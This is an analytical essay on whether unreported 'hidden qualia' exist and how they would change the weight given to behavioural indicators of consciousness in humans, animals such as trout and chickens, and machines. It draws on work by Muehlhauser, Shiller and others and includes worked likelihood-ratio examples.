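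Ronald Melzack, Patrick Wall and Tony Ty questioned 138 people at an emergency clinic and reported in 1982 that 37% had felt no pain when they were injured. For most of them, pain began within an hour, but for a few it took nine hours or more. These people were alert and coherent, and they knew what pain is. Some may have felt a brief pain and forgotten it, as the soccer player with the sprained ankle might have, but it is harder to believe that they forgot hours of pain.

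There is a physiological explanation that does not involve hidden pain. The brain can send signals down to the spinal cord that weaken incoming signals of damage. If those incoming signals never reached the parts of the brain that respond when people report pain, we have little reason to think the patients were suffering without knowing it. If those parts were fully active, the case would look much more like G.K.'s unseen face, and we could not dismiss hidden pain so easily.

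Sleepwalkers are a less certain example. One review, *Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep Are the Main Features*, says that people do not feel pain during these episodes, while the 2026 article on children and adults says only that they are less sensitive to it. The review also says that patients often have amnesia for the episode. A sleepwalker who finds a bruise in the morning and remembers no pain may have felt pain when she hit the table and then forgotten it.

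### Which verdicts are secure?

This is how the cases compare, starting with the one in which it is safest to say that there was no experience of the relevant kind:

| Case | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal and simple learning in a severed spinal cord | The cord might have experiences of its own |
| Injury that does not hurt at first | People might forget a brief pain, or have one that they can't introspect |
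| Drinking more after a hidden smile | A mood rating might miss a slight feeling |
| Automatisms in an absence seizure | The person can neither answer at the time nor remember later |
| Sleepwalking and confusional arousals | People often report an experience if someone asks at once |
| Obeying commands under anaesthesia | Many of those who respond also signal pain |

The order of the middle cases is debatable. I would not change the two ends. →

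## How would hidden qualia change the weight of one indicator against another?

An indicator's appearance in a sleepwalker, who may have been dreaming, should count against it less than its appearance in a severed spinal cord, which almost certainly felt nothing. It is hard to say how much less, because nobody has counted how often people steer around chairs or how often they report seeing them. The figures in the following example are therefore invented. They illustrate how the weights of two indicators change as we become less sure that people who report nothing felt nothing.

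Let *r* be the share of human performances of a feature that come with a reported experience. Let *h* be the chance that an unreported performance was conscious all the same. If people who report an experience really had one, the true share of conscious performances is

*r* + *h*(1 − *r*)

Here *h* covers only experiences connected with the performance, so it excludes a constant background hum. The formula applies equally to experiences that people forgot or didn't mention.

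Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy compares two features, making plans for next week (feature A) and steering around a chair (feature B). Suppose that A comes with a reported experience 95% of the time and B 50% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of everything human brains do, including regulating digestion and keeping the body upright, comes with a reported experience.

### The arithmetic

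An indicator's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the feature is if whatever has it is conscious than if it is not. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (Koch, 2026) uses the form of Bayes' rule in which the odds of consciousness after we observe an indicator equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. We can therefore find the ratio by dividing the odds of consciousness for processing with the feature by the odds for all processing.

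If *h* = 0, no unreported performance is conscious. The odds that a performance of A is conscious are then 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. For B they are 0.5 to 0.5, or 1, and for all processing they are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A's likelihood ratio is 19 ÷ 0.25 = 76, and B's is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

Now suppose that half of all unreported processing is conscious. A's true share rises to 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, which gives odds of 39. B's rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, with odds of 3. The share for all processing rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, with odds of 1.5. The ratios are now 39 ÷ 1.5 = 26 and 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The same steps with *h* = 0.9 give the last row of this table:

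| *h* | A: share (odds) | B: share (odds) | All processing: share (odds) | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 (19) | 0.5 (1) | 0.2 (0.25) | 76 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 (39) | 0.75 (3) | 0.6 (1.5) | 26 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 (199) | 0.95 (19) | 0.92 (11.5) | about 17 | about 1.7 |

So if hidden qualia are spread evenly over everything that people do without reporting an experience, both indicators get weaker, but A's ratio is still more than ten times B's in the last row. This comparison doesn't depend on the invented 20%, because we divide both features' odds by the same number.

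Although almost every performance of A was conscious to begin with, A loses weight because so many other processes are now conscious that A is less typical of consciousness. Imagine 100,000 things that human brains do, of which 1,000 are performances of A. With *h* = 0, 20,000 of them are conscious, including 950 performances of A (4.75%). The 80,000 unconscious ones include 50 performances of A (0.0625%). With *h* = 0.5, 60,000 are conscious, including 975 performances of A (about 1.6%). The 40,000 unconscious ones include 25 performances of A, which is still 0.0625%.

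The ratio falls even though the probability that a performance of B is conscious rises from 50% to 75% and then to 95%. When *h* is 0.9, a human process picked at random is already 92% likely to be conscious, so learning that it involved steering around a chair raises that probability only slightly.

Few people will be confident of a particular value of *h*. They can use their probability-weighted average, because the true share rises linearly with *h*. Someone who sees a 10% chance that half of all unreported processing is conscious, and a 90% chance that none of it is, has an average *h* of 0.05. For her, A's ratio is about 64 and B's is 3.5, so a modest suspicion that hidden qualia are widespread should change her weights only slightly.

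### If hidden experience clusters in one place

B does much better if the hidden experience is all in the right place. Suppose that nine-tenths of the unreported performances of B are conscious but no other unreported processing is. B's true share is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, the same as A's. If we keep the figure for all processing at 20%, both features have a likelihood ratio of 76. (Strictly, that figure should rise slightly, because performances of B are part of all processing. If they make up 1% of it, 20% becomes 20.45%, and both ratios fall to about 74.)

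B has ten times as many unreported performances as A, so the two features tie only if an unreported performance of B is one-tenth as likely to be unconscious as one of A. If half of A's unreported performances were conscious, for example, 95% of B's would have to be.

We would also have to be confident that the clustering is real. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is, and otherwise thinks that no unreported processing is conscious, should raise B's ratio only from 4 to about 4.8. Even if she puts the chance at 50%, she should raise the ratio only to about 10.5.

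Shiller points out that the cerebellum has few connections to the parts of the cortex that form beliefs, which suggests why hidden experiences might cluster. If indicator B depends mainly on a region like this and indicator A doesn't, any experiences that go with B are more likely to escape introspection.

But poor connections would produce the same lack of reports if there were no experience. They explain why people's denials might be weak evidence in B's case, but give us no reason to set *h* at 0.9 rather than 0.1. To justify the higher value, we would need independent grounds for thinking that the processing behind B produces experience. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which says that feedback loops in visual areas are enough for experience, could provide those grounds for some kinds of vision if the loops turned out to be strong when people steer around things they say they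 can't see.

### Does A go with experience, or with reporting it?

Suppose the police learn of burglaries only when victims telephone them, and count every other house as safe. Their records will make it look as if burglars strongly prefer houses with telephones. A researcher who trusted the records might recommend removing telephones to prevent burglaries.

Reports of experience could mislead us in the same way. To plan for next week, you have to keep a thought in mind, put it into concepts and remember it long enough to act on it. You need much the same abilities to tell an experimenter what you were experiencing. A may therefore correlate with *reported* experience because it relies on many of the same abilities as introspection, whether or not it has any special connection with experience itself.

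This would be enough to produce the figures we started with. Suppose that A and B are both conscious 95% of the time, but that people can report every experience that goes with A and only just over half of those that go with B. Experimenters would then find reported experience in 95% of performances of A and 50% of performances of B. They would find the same percentages if B really were conscious only half the time. With more reports of the same kind, we could measure the two percentages more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

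This casts doubt on A's lead over B but not on A itself, because the experiences that people reported while planning were real. The worry is also less serious for some abilities that seem to need consciousness. In the experiment with masked arrowheads, people who saw the arrowheads learned when they began to point the wrong way, which people could do without thinking about their own minds. But they may have needed to hold the arrowheads in working memory, which they would also need to do to report them.

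Even without hidden qualia, the reported share is hard to measure because it depends on what experimenters ask. Birch discusses an experiment by Scott, Samaha and colleagues in which people learned to connect a spoken name with a picture, although they supposedly perceived both unconsciously. The experimenters excluded people who said they had heard the name, but Birch notes that they may not have excluded people who heard a sound and couldn't tell that it was a name. If those people belong in the conscious group, the reported share for this kind of learning is higher than it seemed.

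Simple learning raises a larger version of the same problem. Some critics cited by Birch, including Peter Lovibond and David Shanks, maintain that *all* associative learning in humans requires awareness of how the stimuli are related. If they are right, some of the human evidence against treating learned avoidance as an indicator of consciousness fails, even without an appeal to hidden qualia.

### When no unconscious cases are left

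As *h* nears 1, A's likelihood ratio approaches 16 and B's approaches 1.6. These weights become meaningless even as they converge, because at *h* = 1 there are no unconscious performances, and calculating the odds would mean dividing by zero.

The problem arises well before that. Of 1,000 performances of A, 50 are unreported. If *h* is 0.9, five of them are unconscious, and if *h* is 0.99, an average of one in every 2,000 performances is unconscious. A's weight depends entirely on these rare cases, and nobody can identify them. If *h* is 0.99 for both A and B, A's ratio is about ten times B's, but if *h* is instead 0.999 for B, the two ratios are equal. A difference of less than one percentage point in *h*, which nobody can measure, would therefore decide whether steering around a chair counts a tenth as much as making plans or just as much.

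A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. To check this, we need to know whether it rained. Koch argues that nobody can calibrate indicators of consciousness in machines, because we don't independently know of any conscious machines. He thinks that in biological cases, several converging kinds of evidence partly constrain the relation between indicators and consciousness. Widespread hidden qualia would loosen that constraint even in humans, because we would know of many people who were conscious of something but hardly any who were not.

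Koch also cites a more hopeful argument by Matthias Michel, that scientists don't always need a perfect standard if they can compare several methods they partly trust. People improved thermometers this way, by comparing them with one another. But this works only if some methods can detect what others miss, and every way of questioning people would miss a strictly hidden experience.

Hidden qualia would make some features harder to calibrate than others. We could still be fairly confident that a severed spinal cord is unconscious, so we could still use it to show that withdrawal and some simple learning can happen without experience. We would lose the human cases that seem to show the same for more complex features, such as reaching for objects or choosing between them, because the evidence that people felt nothing in those cases comes mostly from what they say.

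### Weights from theories and experts

Researchers can also take their weights from theories and expert opinion. In *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, de Weerd (2024) proposes that theorists attach a probability to each marker their theory suggests. He illustrates this with global workspace theory, according to which a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory, planning and speech. An animal with a broadcasting network as complete as ours might be 90% likely to be conscious, and one with only some structure for sharing information across its brain might be 20% likely.

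These percentages are not likelihood ratios, and the strength of evidence they imply depends on our prior probability. If we already gave the animal a 20% chance of being conscious, discovering the simpler structure doesn't change our estimate. If we gave it a 1% chance, the discovery has a likelihood ratio of about 25.

de Weerd suggests using people with brain injuries to adjust the weights. If a patient has lost part of the network but still describes her experiences as anyone else would, that part is probably not essential, and simpler markers deserve more weight. This method would survive hidden qualia, because it relies on what people report and not on what they deny. But every patient who can contribute has kept the machinery for reporting, so the method could never show that experience is possible without that machinery.

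Shiller has since worked on the problem of weighing indicators. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 indicators as evidence for or against 20 more general features, such as attention and self-modelling. How much each feature matters depends on which of 13 perspectives on consciousness one adopts. The researchers calculate a result for each perspective and then average the results, weighting them either equally or by how plausible experts find each perspective.

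Shiller and colleagues describe each feature by its "support", which is the likelihood ratio for finding it, and its "demandingness", which is greater the more rarely unconscious systems have it. In the worked example, if hidden qualia are spread evenly, both features lose support but stay as demanding as before. If hidden experience clusters in B's unreported cases, B gains support and also becomes more demanding, because it is now ten times rarer among unconscious processes.

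The model also gives some sense of how extravagant a ratio of 76 is. These are the ratios that Shiller and colleagues obtained for all the indicator evidence about each system taken together:

| System | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Humans | 28.33 |
| Chickens | 4.6 |
| Large language models of 2024 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.05 |

Ratios below 1 are evidence against consciousness. Shiller and colleagues start from a probability of one in six, chosen mainly for illustration, and arrive at 85% for humans and a little under 50% for chickens. The human figure is below 100% because they deliberately leave out what we know from our own case. They warn against taking the final probabilities at face value, since these depend heavily on the starting point. They put more trust in the order of the systems and in whether the evidence counts for or against consciousness.

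They chose the weights by consulting specialists and the literature. They explain that one could normally improve such weights by learning how common a feature is among conscious systems, but nobody can directly assess which systems are conscious. That leaves only indirect evidence, such as common judgements about which ones are. Someone who believes in hidden qualia would add that common judgements about sleepwalkers and people with blindsight are part of the dispute.

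We also risk counting the same evidence twice. Shiller and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy to check it. They admit that many of their indicators are related in ways that their model ignores. If we decide that people who deny having an experience often had one, we have to revise the weights of learned avoidance, wound guarding and visually guided reaching together, rather than treat the three revisions as independent discoveries.

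*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger model that makes the choice of theory more explicit. It distinguishes five levels for describing a system: its behaviour, its computations, the causal structure that carries them out, the organism's regulation of itself, and the organism's dealings with its environment. Users estimate how likely each level is to be the one that matters for consciousness. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 under different assumptions. Chandaria and colleagues present this to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an established range.

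In their examples, evidence about a system's detailed organisation carries more weight than evidence about its surface behaviour. If the same is true of animals, arguments about human reports may matter less than they seem to. If a fish steers around an obstacle using circuits much like those people use when they report seeing one, that similarity might outweigh any ratio we could calculate from how often people report experience when they steer.

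Koch objects that the Digital Consciousness Model's results may be coherent given its inputs without anyone being able to check them against known cases. The same is true of the worked example, where the arithmetic is right but the figures of 95%, 50% and 20% don't come from any experiment.

### From people to trout

Suppose we give a trout a 20% chance of being conscious and then watch it steer around a rock. If we use B's ratio of 4 from the human example, the probability rises to 50%. If half of all unreported human processing is conscious, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 33%. If 90% is conscious, it rises only to 29%. Discovering more experience in people would therefore lower our estimate for the trout, which seems backwards.

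We could avoid this result by raising the 20%, on the grounds that experience has turned out to be more common than we thought. But in his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Shiller said that accepting hidden qualia implies little about whether rats, chickens or fish have qualia. (He thought that denying them might imply more. If experience requires introspection, and introspection is as sophisticated as it seems, few animals may have any experience.)

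It would be better not to borrow the lower ratio at all. B lost weight because so much other human processing turned out to be conscious. Steering around chairs is then a smaller part of our conscious lives, but conscious creatures are no less likely to steer around things. To assess the trout, we want to know how common a feature is among creatures that are sometimes conscious and among creatures that never are. We can't learn this directly by counting human performances, because all humans counted are conscious creatures.

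The difference could also make a feature better evidence of consciousness in an animal than it seems from the human figures. An experienced driver can change gear while thinking about something else because she once concentrated on learning how. If some unconscious performances depend on earlier conscious ones, a creature that had never been conscious might be incapable of them, even though people do them unconsciously every day.

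On the other hand, trout may steer around things in a different way from people. Muehlhauser stresses in his report for Open Philanthropy that different kinds of animals may achieve similar behaviour by different means, just as programmers can sort a list with many different algorithms. People might usually steer using conscious vision while trout never do, or the other way round. Trout can't report their experiences, so we can't correct for this difference by measuring how often they report conscious vision.

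Koch calls this the problem of transfer and distinguishes it from calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated indicator needs a further assumption, which he calls a bridge, before we can apply it to a different kind of system. He is concerned with the step from animals to machines. The step from people to trout is shorter, since trout have neurons and share ancestors with us, but it still needs a bridge.

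Experiments can partly test whether human indicators apply to other animals. Crump and Birch discuss a study in which macaques behaved strikingly like people perceiving a stimulus consciously in some conditions and unconsciously in others. This is some reason to think that human patterns carry over to macaques. But scientists call the human perception unconscious in the latter conditions because people deny seeing the stimulus. Birch makes a similar point about masking, which researchers calibrate by assuming that healthy adults can report their experiences accurately. If the people had hidden experiences, the macaques may have had them too, and the two species would match just as well.

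### Which real features would gain?

Researchers use many indicators besides planning and steering. The philosopher Leonard Dung mentions preferences for painkillers, lasting changes in behaviour after an injury, trade-offs between competing needs, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Hidden qualia would strengthen an indicator most if the case against it rests mainly on people's reports that they felt nothing.

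Visually guided action is the clearest example. People discount it as an indicator because some patients reach accurately or walk around obstacles while denying that they see what guides them. If those patients had visual experiences they couldn't introspect, most of the evidence for discounting it would disappear. Some of that evidence may disappear anyway, if Phillips is right that people with blindsight under-report what they see. But robots also steer around furniture, so visually guided action would not be proof of experience even if every human case were conscious.

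Wound guarding would also gain weight as an indicator, though we know less about how often people do it without feeling pain. If hidden pains exist, wound guarding is a natural place to look for them, because it makes sense as a response to something that hurts. However, decerebrate rats also lick their wounds, and the inference that they feel nothing doesn't rest on self-reports.

Learned avoidance is a weaker indicator. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published their personal opinions after finishing Rethink Priorities' survey of 53 features. Marcus Davis was most surprised by how widespread conditioned learning is. He found reports of it in almost everything the team had studied, including single-celled organisms, and in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. He acknowledged that this could be weak evidence that sentience is widespread, but he decided the learning was not very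 impressive and largely disregarded it.

Davis later explained the choice with an extreme example. If you thought that some behaviour indicated sentience and then discovered that rocks do it, you could become more confident that rocks are sentient or less confident in the indicator. Hidden qualia make the first option more attractive when the surprising case is a sleeping person who learns to expect a puff of air, but not when it is a single cell, because cells give no reports that could be wrong. Learned avoidance would therefore regain any weight it lost because of unaware humans, but not the weight it lost for other reasons.

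Much the same applies to simple reactions to harmful stimuli, which *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?* (Waldhorn, 2019) classifies as able to happen unconsciously. Hidden qualia would cast doubt on that classification if a person's brain was processing the injury while she denied feeling it, but not if the signals never got past her spinal cord.

### Which would lose their special standing?

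Report would lose the most weight, because the absence of a report would be weaker evidence that a process was unconscious. Reports of experience would remain reliable, since in the worked example everyone who reports an experience has one, whatever the value of *h*. With *h* = 0, the absence of a report proves that a human process was unconscious. For higher values of *h*, we can measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio, where 1 means no evidence. With *h* = 0.5, an unreported process has even odds of being conscious, compared with odds of 1.5 for all processing, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. With *h* = 0.9, it is 9 ÷ 11.5, or about 0.78.

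de Weerd describes a view on which finding an indicator can change our confidence that a system is conscious but failing to find it can't. Strictly, this is impossible. If a feature is more common among conscious systems, lacking it must count at least slightly against consciousness. But the two effects can be very unequal. Shiller and colleagues give a ratio of 16.5 for the presence of one type of feature and 0.69 for its absence. If hidden qualia were common, report would be a feature of this lopsided kind. It would be excellent evidence in someone who could give it, and its absence would tell us little about anyone else.

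A missing verbal report would tell us even less about animals, which can't speak whether or not they are conscious. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* argues, without relying on hidden qualia, that looking for human-like signs such as verbal report risks underestimating consciousness in animals and overestimating it in language models. It therefore recommends starting from the assumption that many animals are conscious.

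Uncertainty monitoring has a similar problem. An animal shows it by, for example, skipping a test that it is likely to fail. Muehlhauser's table for Open Philanthropy lists it as present in humans and probably in chimpanzees, and suggests that no data were available for cows, chickens, trout, crabs or fruit flies. Uncertainty monitoring appeals to researchers because the animal seems to be reporting on its own state of mind without words.

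That resemblance is also why the selection worry applies to it so strongly. People who notice that they are unsure are already monitoring their own minds, so it makes sense that they can also tell an experimenter what they are experiencing. A macaque that skips hard tests may well have some of the same mechanisms. But if experience doesn't depend on those mechanisms, an animal that never skips a test could feel just as much.

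## What follows for theories of consciousness, animals and machines?

Theorists disagree widely about how much machinery experience requires. Whether an animal that never monitors its own uncertainty could feel as much as one that does depends on the answer. The less machinery experience requires, the more creatures are likely to have it, just as operating systems in general are more common than Microsoft Windows, a comparison from Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy. Hidden qualia matter to this dispute because much of the case for the more demanding theories rests on things people do without reporting any experience.

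### The basic argument for complex accounts

Tye has a first-order theory of consciousness. Very roughly, he holds that a state is conscious if it represents the world or the body without relying on concepts, and is in a position to affect what its owner believes. He concludes that some insects are clearly conscious. Muehlhauser describes what he calls the basic argument for thinking that consciousness must be more complex than this:

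1. According to first-order theories, processing is conscious if it represents the world in the right way and can guide thought or action.
2. The dorsal stream meets this condition when it shapes a reaching hand. So does the processing that lets people with blindsight guess which way a line is tilted.
3. This processing is unconscious.
4. So consciousness requires something more.

The argument leaves open what else is needed. Muehlhauser suggests, for example, that the brain may have to represent part of its visual processing as something the self is attending to.

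Tye would reject step 2 for blindsight. People with blindsight don't believe their own guesses, so he thinks the information behind the guesses is not in a position to affect their beliefs. Muehlhauser thinks that the dorsal stream, at least, comes very close to meeting Tye's conditions, and he finds most of the replies he has seen unpersuasive. He sees real merit in only one, which objects to step 3. According to this reply, the dorsal stream may produce experiences but have no suitable connection to the parts of the brain that introspect, remember and talk. Step 3 would then be false whether the experiences were the person's own or belonged to a conscious subsystem.

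A higher-order theorist can't simply answer here that hidden qualia are impossible, because the basic argument is supposed to give us a reason to move towards theories like hers. She needs support for step 3 that doesn't already assume such a theory. People's reports seemed to provide it, but hidden qualia call those reports into question. She can still appeal to parsimony.

Muehlhauser doesn't discuss one limit of this reply. His examples of processing that meets some first-order conditions also include "smart" webcams and Microsoft Windows. Nobody relies on a webcam's denial of experience to conclude that it is unconscious, so hidden qualia don't weaken this half of the argument. A first-order theorist has to accept that webcams have experiences or add a condition that they fail to meet. Adding a condition means admitting that the original theory was too simple, though a trout might still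 count as conscious under the new one.

Muehlhauser leans towards higher-order theories and says hidden qualia don't settle the matter. They remove a reason for setting stricter requirements for consciousness, but they don't show that looser requirements would be enough.

### Theories built on what people report

Global workspace theorists think that a perception becomes conscious because it is broadcast widely through the brain. Supporters such as Dehaene often base this on comparisons of brain activity when people say they saw a briefly flashed word and when they say they didn't. Activity spreads much more widely when people report seeing the word.

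This comparison assumes that the people who denied seeing the word had no experience of it. If they did experience it, the comparison would identify only the processes behind access and report.

The experiments would still support part of the theory. The people who reported the word did experience it, which suggests that a wide broadcast is enough for experience, at least in a human brain. But the experiments would no longer show that the broadcast is necessary.

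It is also unclear why the broadcast has to be global. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules describe an earlier argument by St. Jules. A small part of the brain can broadcast information to all of its own parts and no further. Unless reaching the whole brain is special in some way, that local broadcast should produce experience too. We can ask people about what their brains broadcast globally, but we may have no way of confirming that a local broadcast feels like anything. A comparison of reported and unreported words would give the same result whether or not it does.

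Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, takes this further in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A spinal reflex also passes on information and changes what other neurons do. So does a single neuron, which adds up the signals for and against firing and then either fires or doesn't. Tomasik asks why these wouldn't be marginally conscious. Many people will keep the word "global" to avoid this conclusion, but they would be relying on what they already believe about neurons rather than on the experiments.

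Recurrent processing theory allows experience without global broadcast, but it has a milder version of the same problem because some of its evidence comes from masked pictures.

The problem carries over to any list of indicators derived from these theories. If an animal's brain broadcasts information as widely as ours does, that remains good evidence of consciousness, because hidden qualia give us no reason to doubt people who report experiences. But if its brain broadcasts information only locally, the theory no longer gives us much reason to think the animal feels nothing. De Weerd's illustrative figure of 20% for an animal with a simpler structure of this kind might then be too low.

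### Does consciousness require a cortex?

Fish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and some researchers conclude from this that fish are not conscious. Muehlhauser finds two kinds of argument that consciousness requires a cortex, or some particular part of it. First, imaging and other studies seem to show that people are aware of activity in certain regions of the cortex but not of activity elsewhere. Second, experience seems to stop when injury destroys or badly disrupts those regions, and to return when they recover. For example, patients in a persistent vegetative state have much less activity than usual in the cortex's association areas, and recovery goes with restored connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

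James Rose, who defends the view that nothing outside the cortex produces experience, relies on several converging lines of evidence. Muehlhauser had time to examine only one, the theory of the two visual streams. Even if that theory is right, it gives Rose limited support. The dorsal stream also runs through the cortex, so the theory would show that some cortical processing is unconscious. To rule out experience produced outside the cortex, Rose needs a similar pattern for pain, emotion, memory and so on, and Muehlhauser expected the evidence there to be less developed than it is for vision.

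Muehlhauser borrows an analogy to explain how the two streams might cooperate. An operator on Earth picks out a rock on Mars, and a partly independent robot works out how to move its arm and grasp it. If we asked the operator what closing the gripper felt like, she would truthfully say that she didn't feel it. Her answer would be no evidence about whether the robot felt anything, though we have other reasons to doubt that it did. Similarly, when a person says she is unaware of what her cerebellum or midbrain is doing, her report may be no evidence about whether anything is felt there.

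The argument from injury has a similar weakness. If introspection and speech depend on the cortex, a patient who has lost the use of it will report nothing, whether or not she still feels anything.

Children with hydranencephaly are missing almost all of their cerebral hemispheres, with fluid in their place. Björn Merker, who drew attention to them in 2007, described children who smile and laugh, prefer certain tunes and toys, and cry or arch their backs when displeased. In a later survey of 108 main caregivers of children with the condition, 94% thought their child could feel pain, and 88% said the child took turns with them during play. Muehlhauser doesn't think this refutes the view that a cortex is necessary for consciousness. The children can't describe any experiences, they usually have some small remnants of cortex, and other parts of a developing brain may take over work that the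 cortex normally does.

Both sides can also cite the case of Mike, a chicken whose owner cut off most of his head in 1945 but left one ear and most of the brain stem. Mike lived for another 18 months, fed with an eyedropper. He reportedly walked normally, tried to preen himself and gurgled when he tried to crow. Some observers will conclude that a brain stem can produce experience, and others that a chicken can do all this without experience.

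Even perfect evidence about consciousness in people wouldn't settle whether fish are conscious. Muehlhauser notes that some functions essential to consciousness may have moved into the cortex after it evolved in mammals, and that other animals may still carry them out elsewhere in the brain. He judges the case that consciousness requires a cortex to be weak, or at least equivocal. Hidden qualia are only one of his reasons, and he would probably have reached the same conclusion without them.

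### Can Shiller and Muehlhauser both be right?

Muehlhauser wrote that hidden qualia have "substantial implications" for how we should weight different indicator features. This seems to conflict with what Shiller told him in their conversation for Open Philanthropy, that accepting the possibility of hidden qualia implies little about rats, chickens or fish.

Shiller considers what follows if hidden qualia are *possible*, while Muehlhauser considers what follows if they exist. Muehlhauser's claim is also about how we rank features, whereas Shiller's is about what we conclude from all of them together. The ranking could change a good deal with little effect on the conclusion. Suppose that steering around obstacles comes to count for more as evidence of consciousness, and planning for next week for less. For an animal that does both, the two changes at least partly offset each other. The case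 for consciousness in a trout, which steers but as far as anyone knows doesn't plan, becomes stronger. If hidden experience is spread evenly over everything that people do without reporting it, as in one version of the worked example, even the ranking stays the same.

It matters more *which* hidden qualia people have. Someone could be certain that duplicate qualia exist, such as a second headache that your other hemisphere might be producing, and still think that trout feel nothing, because each headache would come from half of a human cortex. Cerebellar feelings, however, would show that a brain can produce experience without using its cortex, which would remove one of the main reasons for doubting that fish have any. But nobody has independent evidence of cerebellar feelings, and Shiller's own case for them is no stronger than the case for experience in simple vertebrates. So his remark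 to Muehlhauser seems right about hidden qualia in general, though it would be wrong about cerebellar feelings if someone found better evidence for them.

Shiller also thought that *denying* hidden qualia might leave very few species with any experience. For example, one could argue that chickens would have gained little from introspection.

But this applies only to someone who thinks hidden qualia are impossible. A more moderate sceptic could follow Bayne and deny that people have hidden qualia without denying that chickens feel pain. She could also keep using human reports to discount indicators.

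The pain of a chicken that can't introspect would be a hidden quale by Shiller's definition. This lets us set a lower limit on how confident someone should be that animals have hidden qualia. Suppose a researcher gives trout a 60% chance of being conscious and a 10% chance of being able to introspect. Even if trout can introspect only if they are conscious, introspection accounts for just 10 of the 60 percentage points. She must therefore give at least a 50% chance to trout having hidden qualia.

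This probability is much higher than most people would give to hidden qualia in humans, and the two are consistent. But the discount argument is about humans, so someone who believes in hidden qualia only because she believes fish feel pain has no new reason to doubt a person who reports seeing nothing.

### Muehlhauser's estimates in 2017

Sixty per cent was in fact Muehlhauser's own estimate for trout. He published these figures in 2017:

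| Animal | Probability that it is conscious | Probability that it is conscious in a sense he cares about morally |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Common fruit fly | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | 7% | 20% |

The numbers in the second column are higher because he suspected that the kind of consciousness he cared about was slightly broader than consciousness as people usually define it, which is by pointing to human examples.

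He based these figures on intuition rather than calculation, then tried to work out what was influencing his intuitions. He identified four factors, all of which he thought were very weak evidence: how long ago an animal's ancestors separated from ours, how similar its brain is to ours, how sophisticated its behaviour seems, and how many neurons it has. He also found it hard to justify going below 5% for any animal with at least about 100 times as many neurons as the nematode *C. elegans*, or above 95% for any species other than humans, even chimpanzees.

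Muehlhauser says that the arguments for hidden qualia moved his probabilities "upward a bit", especially those in the second column, by making relatively simple accounts of consciousness more plausible to him. He doesn't mention changing the weight of any particular feature. So the implications he called substantial seem to have had a modest effect on his own conclusions, much as we would expect from Shiller's remark.

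His broader failure to find a dividing line had more effect. He had hoped to find a good reason for the probability of consciousness to drop sharply somewhere, for instance between animals with and without a cortex. When he found none, he could no longer justify treating chickens and fish very differently, and Open Philanthropy began to look into grants for fish welfare. He also had a hunch that arthropods such as flies and crabs, if conscious, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals.

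### Conscious subsystems

If an experience missing from a person's report belongs to a conscious subsystem in their brain, a being other than that person may have been in pain. Fischer and colleagues examine the hypothesis that brains contain many such subsystems, each with experiences that the subject who talks to us cannot access. They count Shiller's hidden qualia among these experiences, although Shiller meant experiences that belong to the speaker. Fischer and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that experiences cut off from one another belong to different subjects, but they note that this is controversial.

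They consider this argument:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

The second premise draws on a thought experiment by Block, in which the Chinese government gives each of its billion citizens a two-way radio and for an hour they signal one another in the same pattern as your neurons. If you are conscious because of how your parts interact, the whole nation should be conscious too. The citizens would still be conscious while using their radios, so one conscious being would have others as its parts. Block intended this as an objection to functionalism, the view that mental states are what they are because of the roles they play, but some philosophers accept the result.

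For the first premise, the philosopher Luke Roelofs points to the cerebral hemispheres, because some patients have lived with only one after surgeons removed the other. According to Muehlhauser's summary, such patients generally stay conscious, recover quickly and hold ordinary jobs. In a related operation, a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect one hemisphere completely but leave it in the skull. If that hemisphere still has experiences, nothing the patient says or does can reveal them.

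Two hemispheres would give us two subjects. The moral consequences get strange when people suppose that there are thousands. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If every 220 million neurons made a conscious subject, a human would contain nearly 400 of them and a chicken one. Suppose we give each premise only a 20% chance (taking the second to be conditional on the first). The chance that both are true is then 4%, and the expected number of subjects in a human brain is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17. Fischer and colleagues repeat the calculation for subsystems the size of the smallest insect brains, with a third assumption, that a whole brain divides into conscious subsystems of that size:

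| Neurons in each subsystem | Chance given to each assumption | Expected subjects in a human | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 20% (two assumptions) | 17 | 1 in a chicken |
| 10,000 | 5% (three assumptions) | 1,076 | 1 in an insect with 10,000 neurons |
| 10,000 | 20% (three assumptions) | 68,801 | 177 in a chicken |

In the second row, the three assumptions have only a one in 8,000 chance of all being true, but the expected number is still over a thousand because a human brain could hold 8.6 million subsystems of that size. The expected number therefore depends mainly on how finely we divide the brain, and nobody knows how finely to divide it. Roelofs adds that if subsystems can overlap, there may be no definite number of them.

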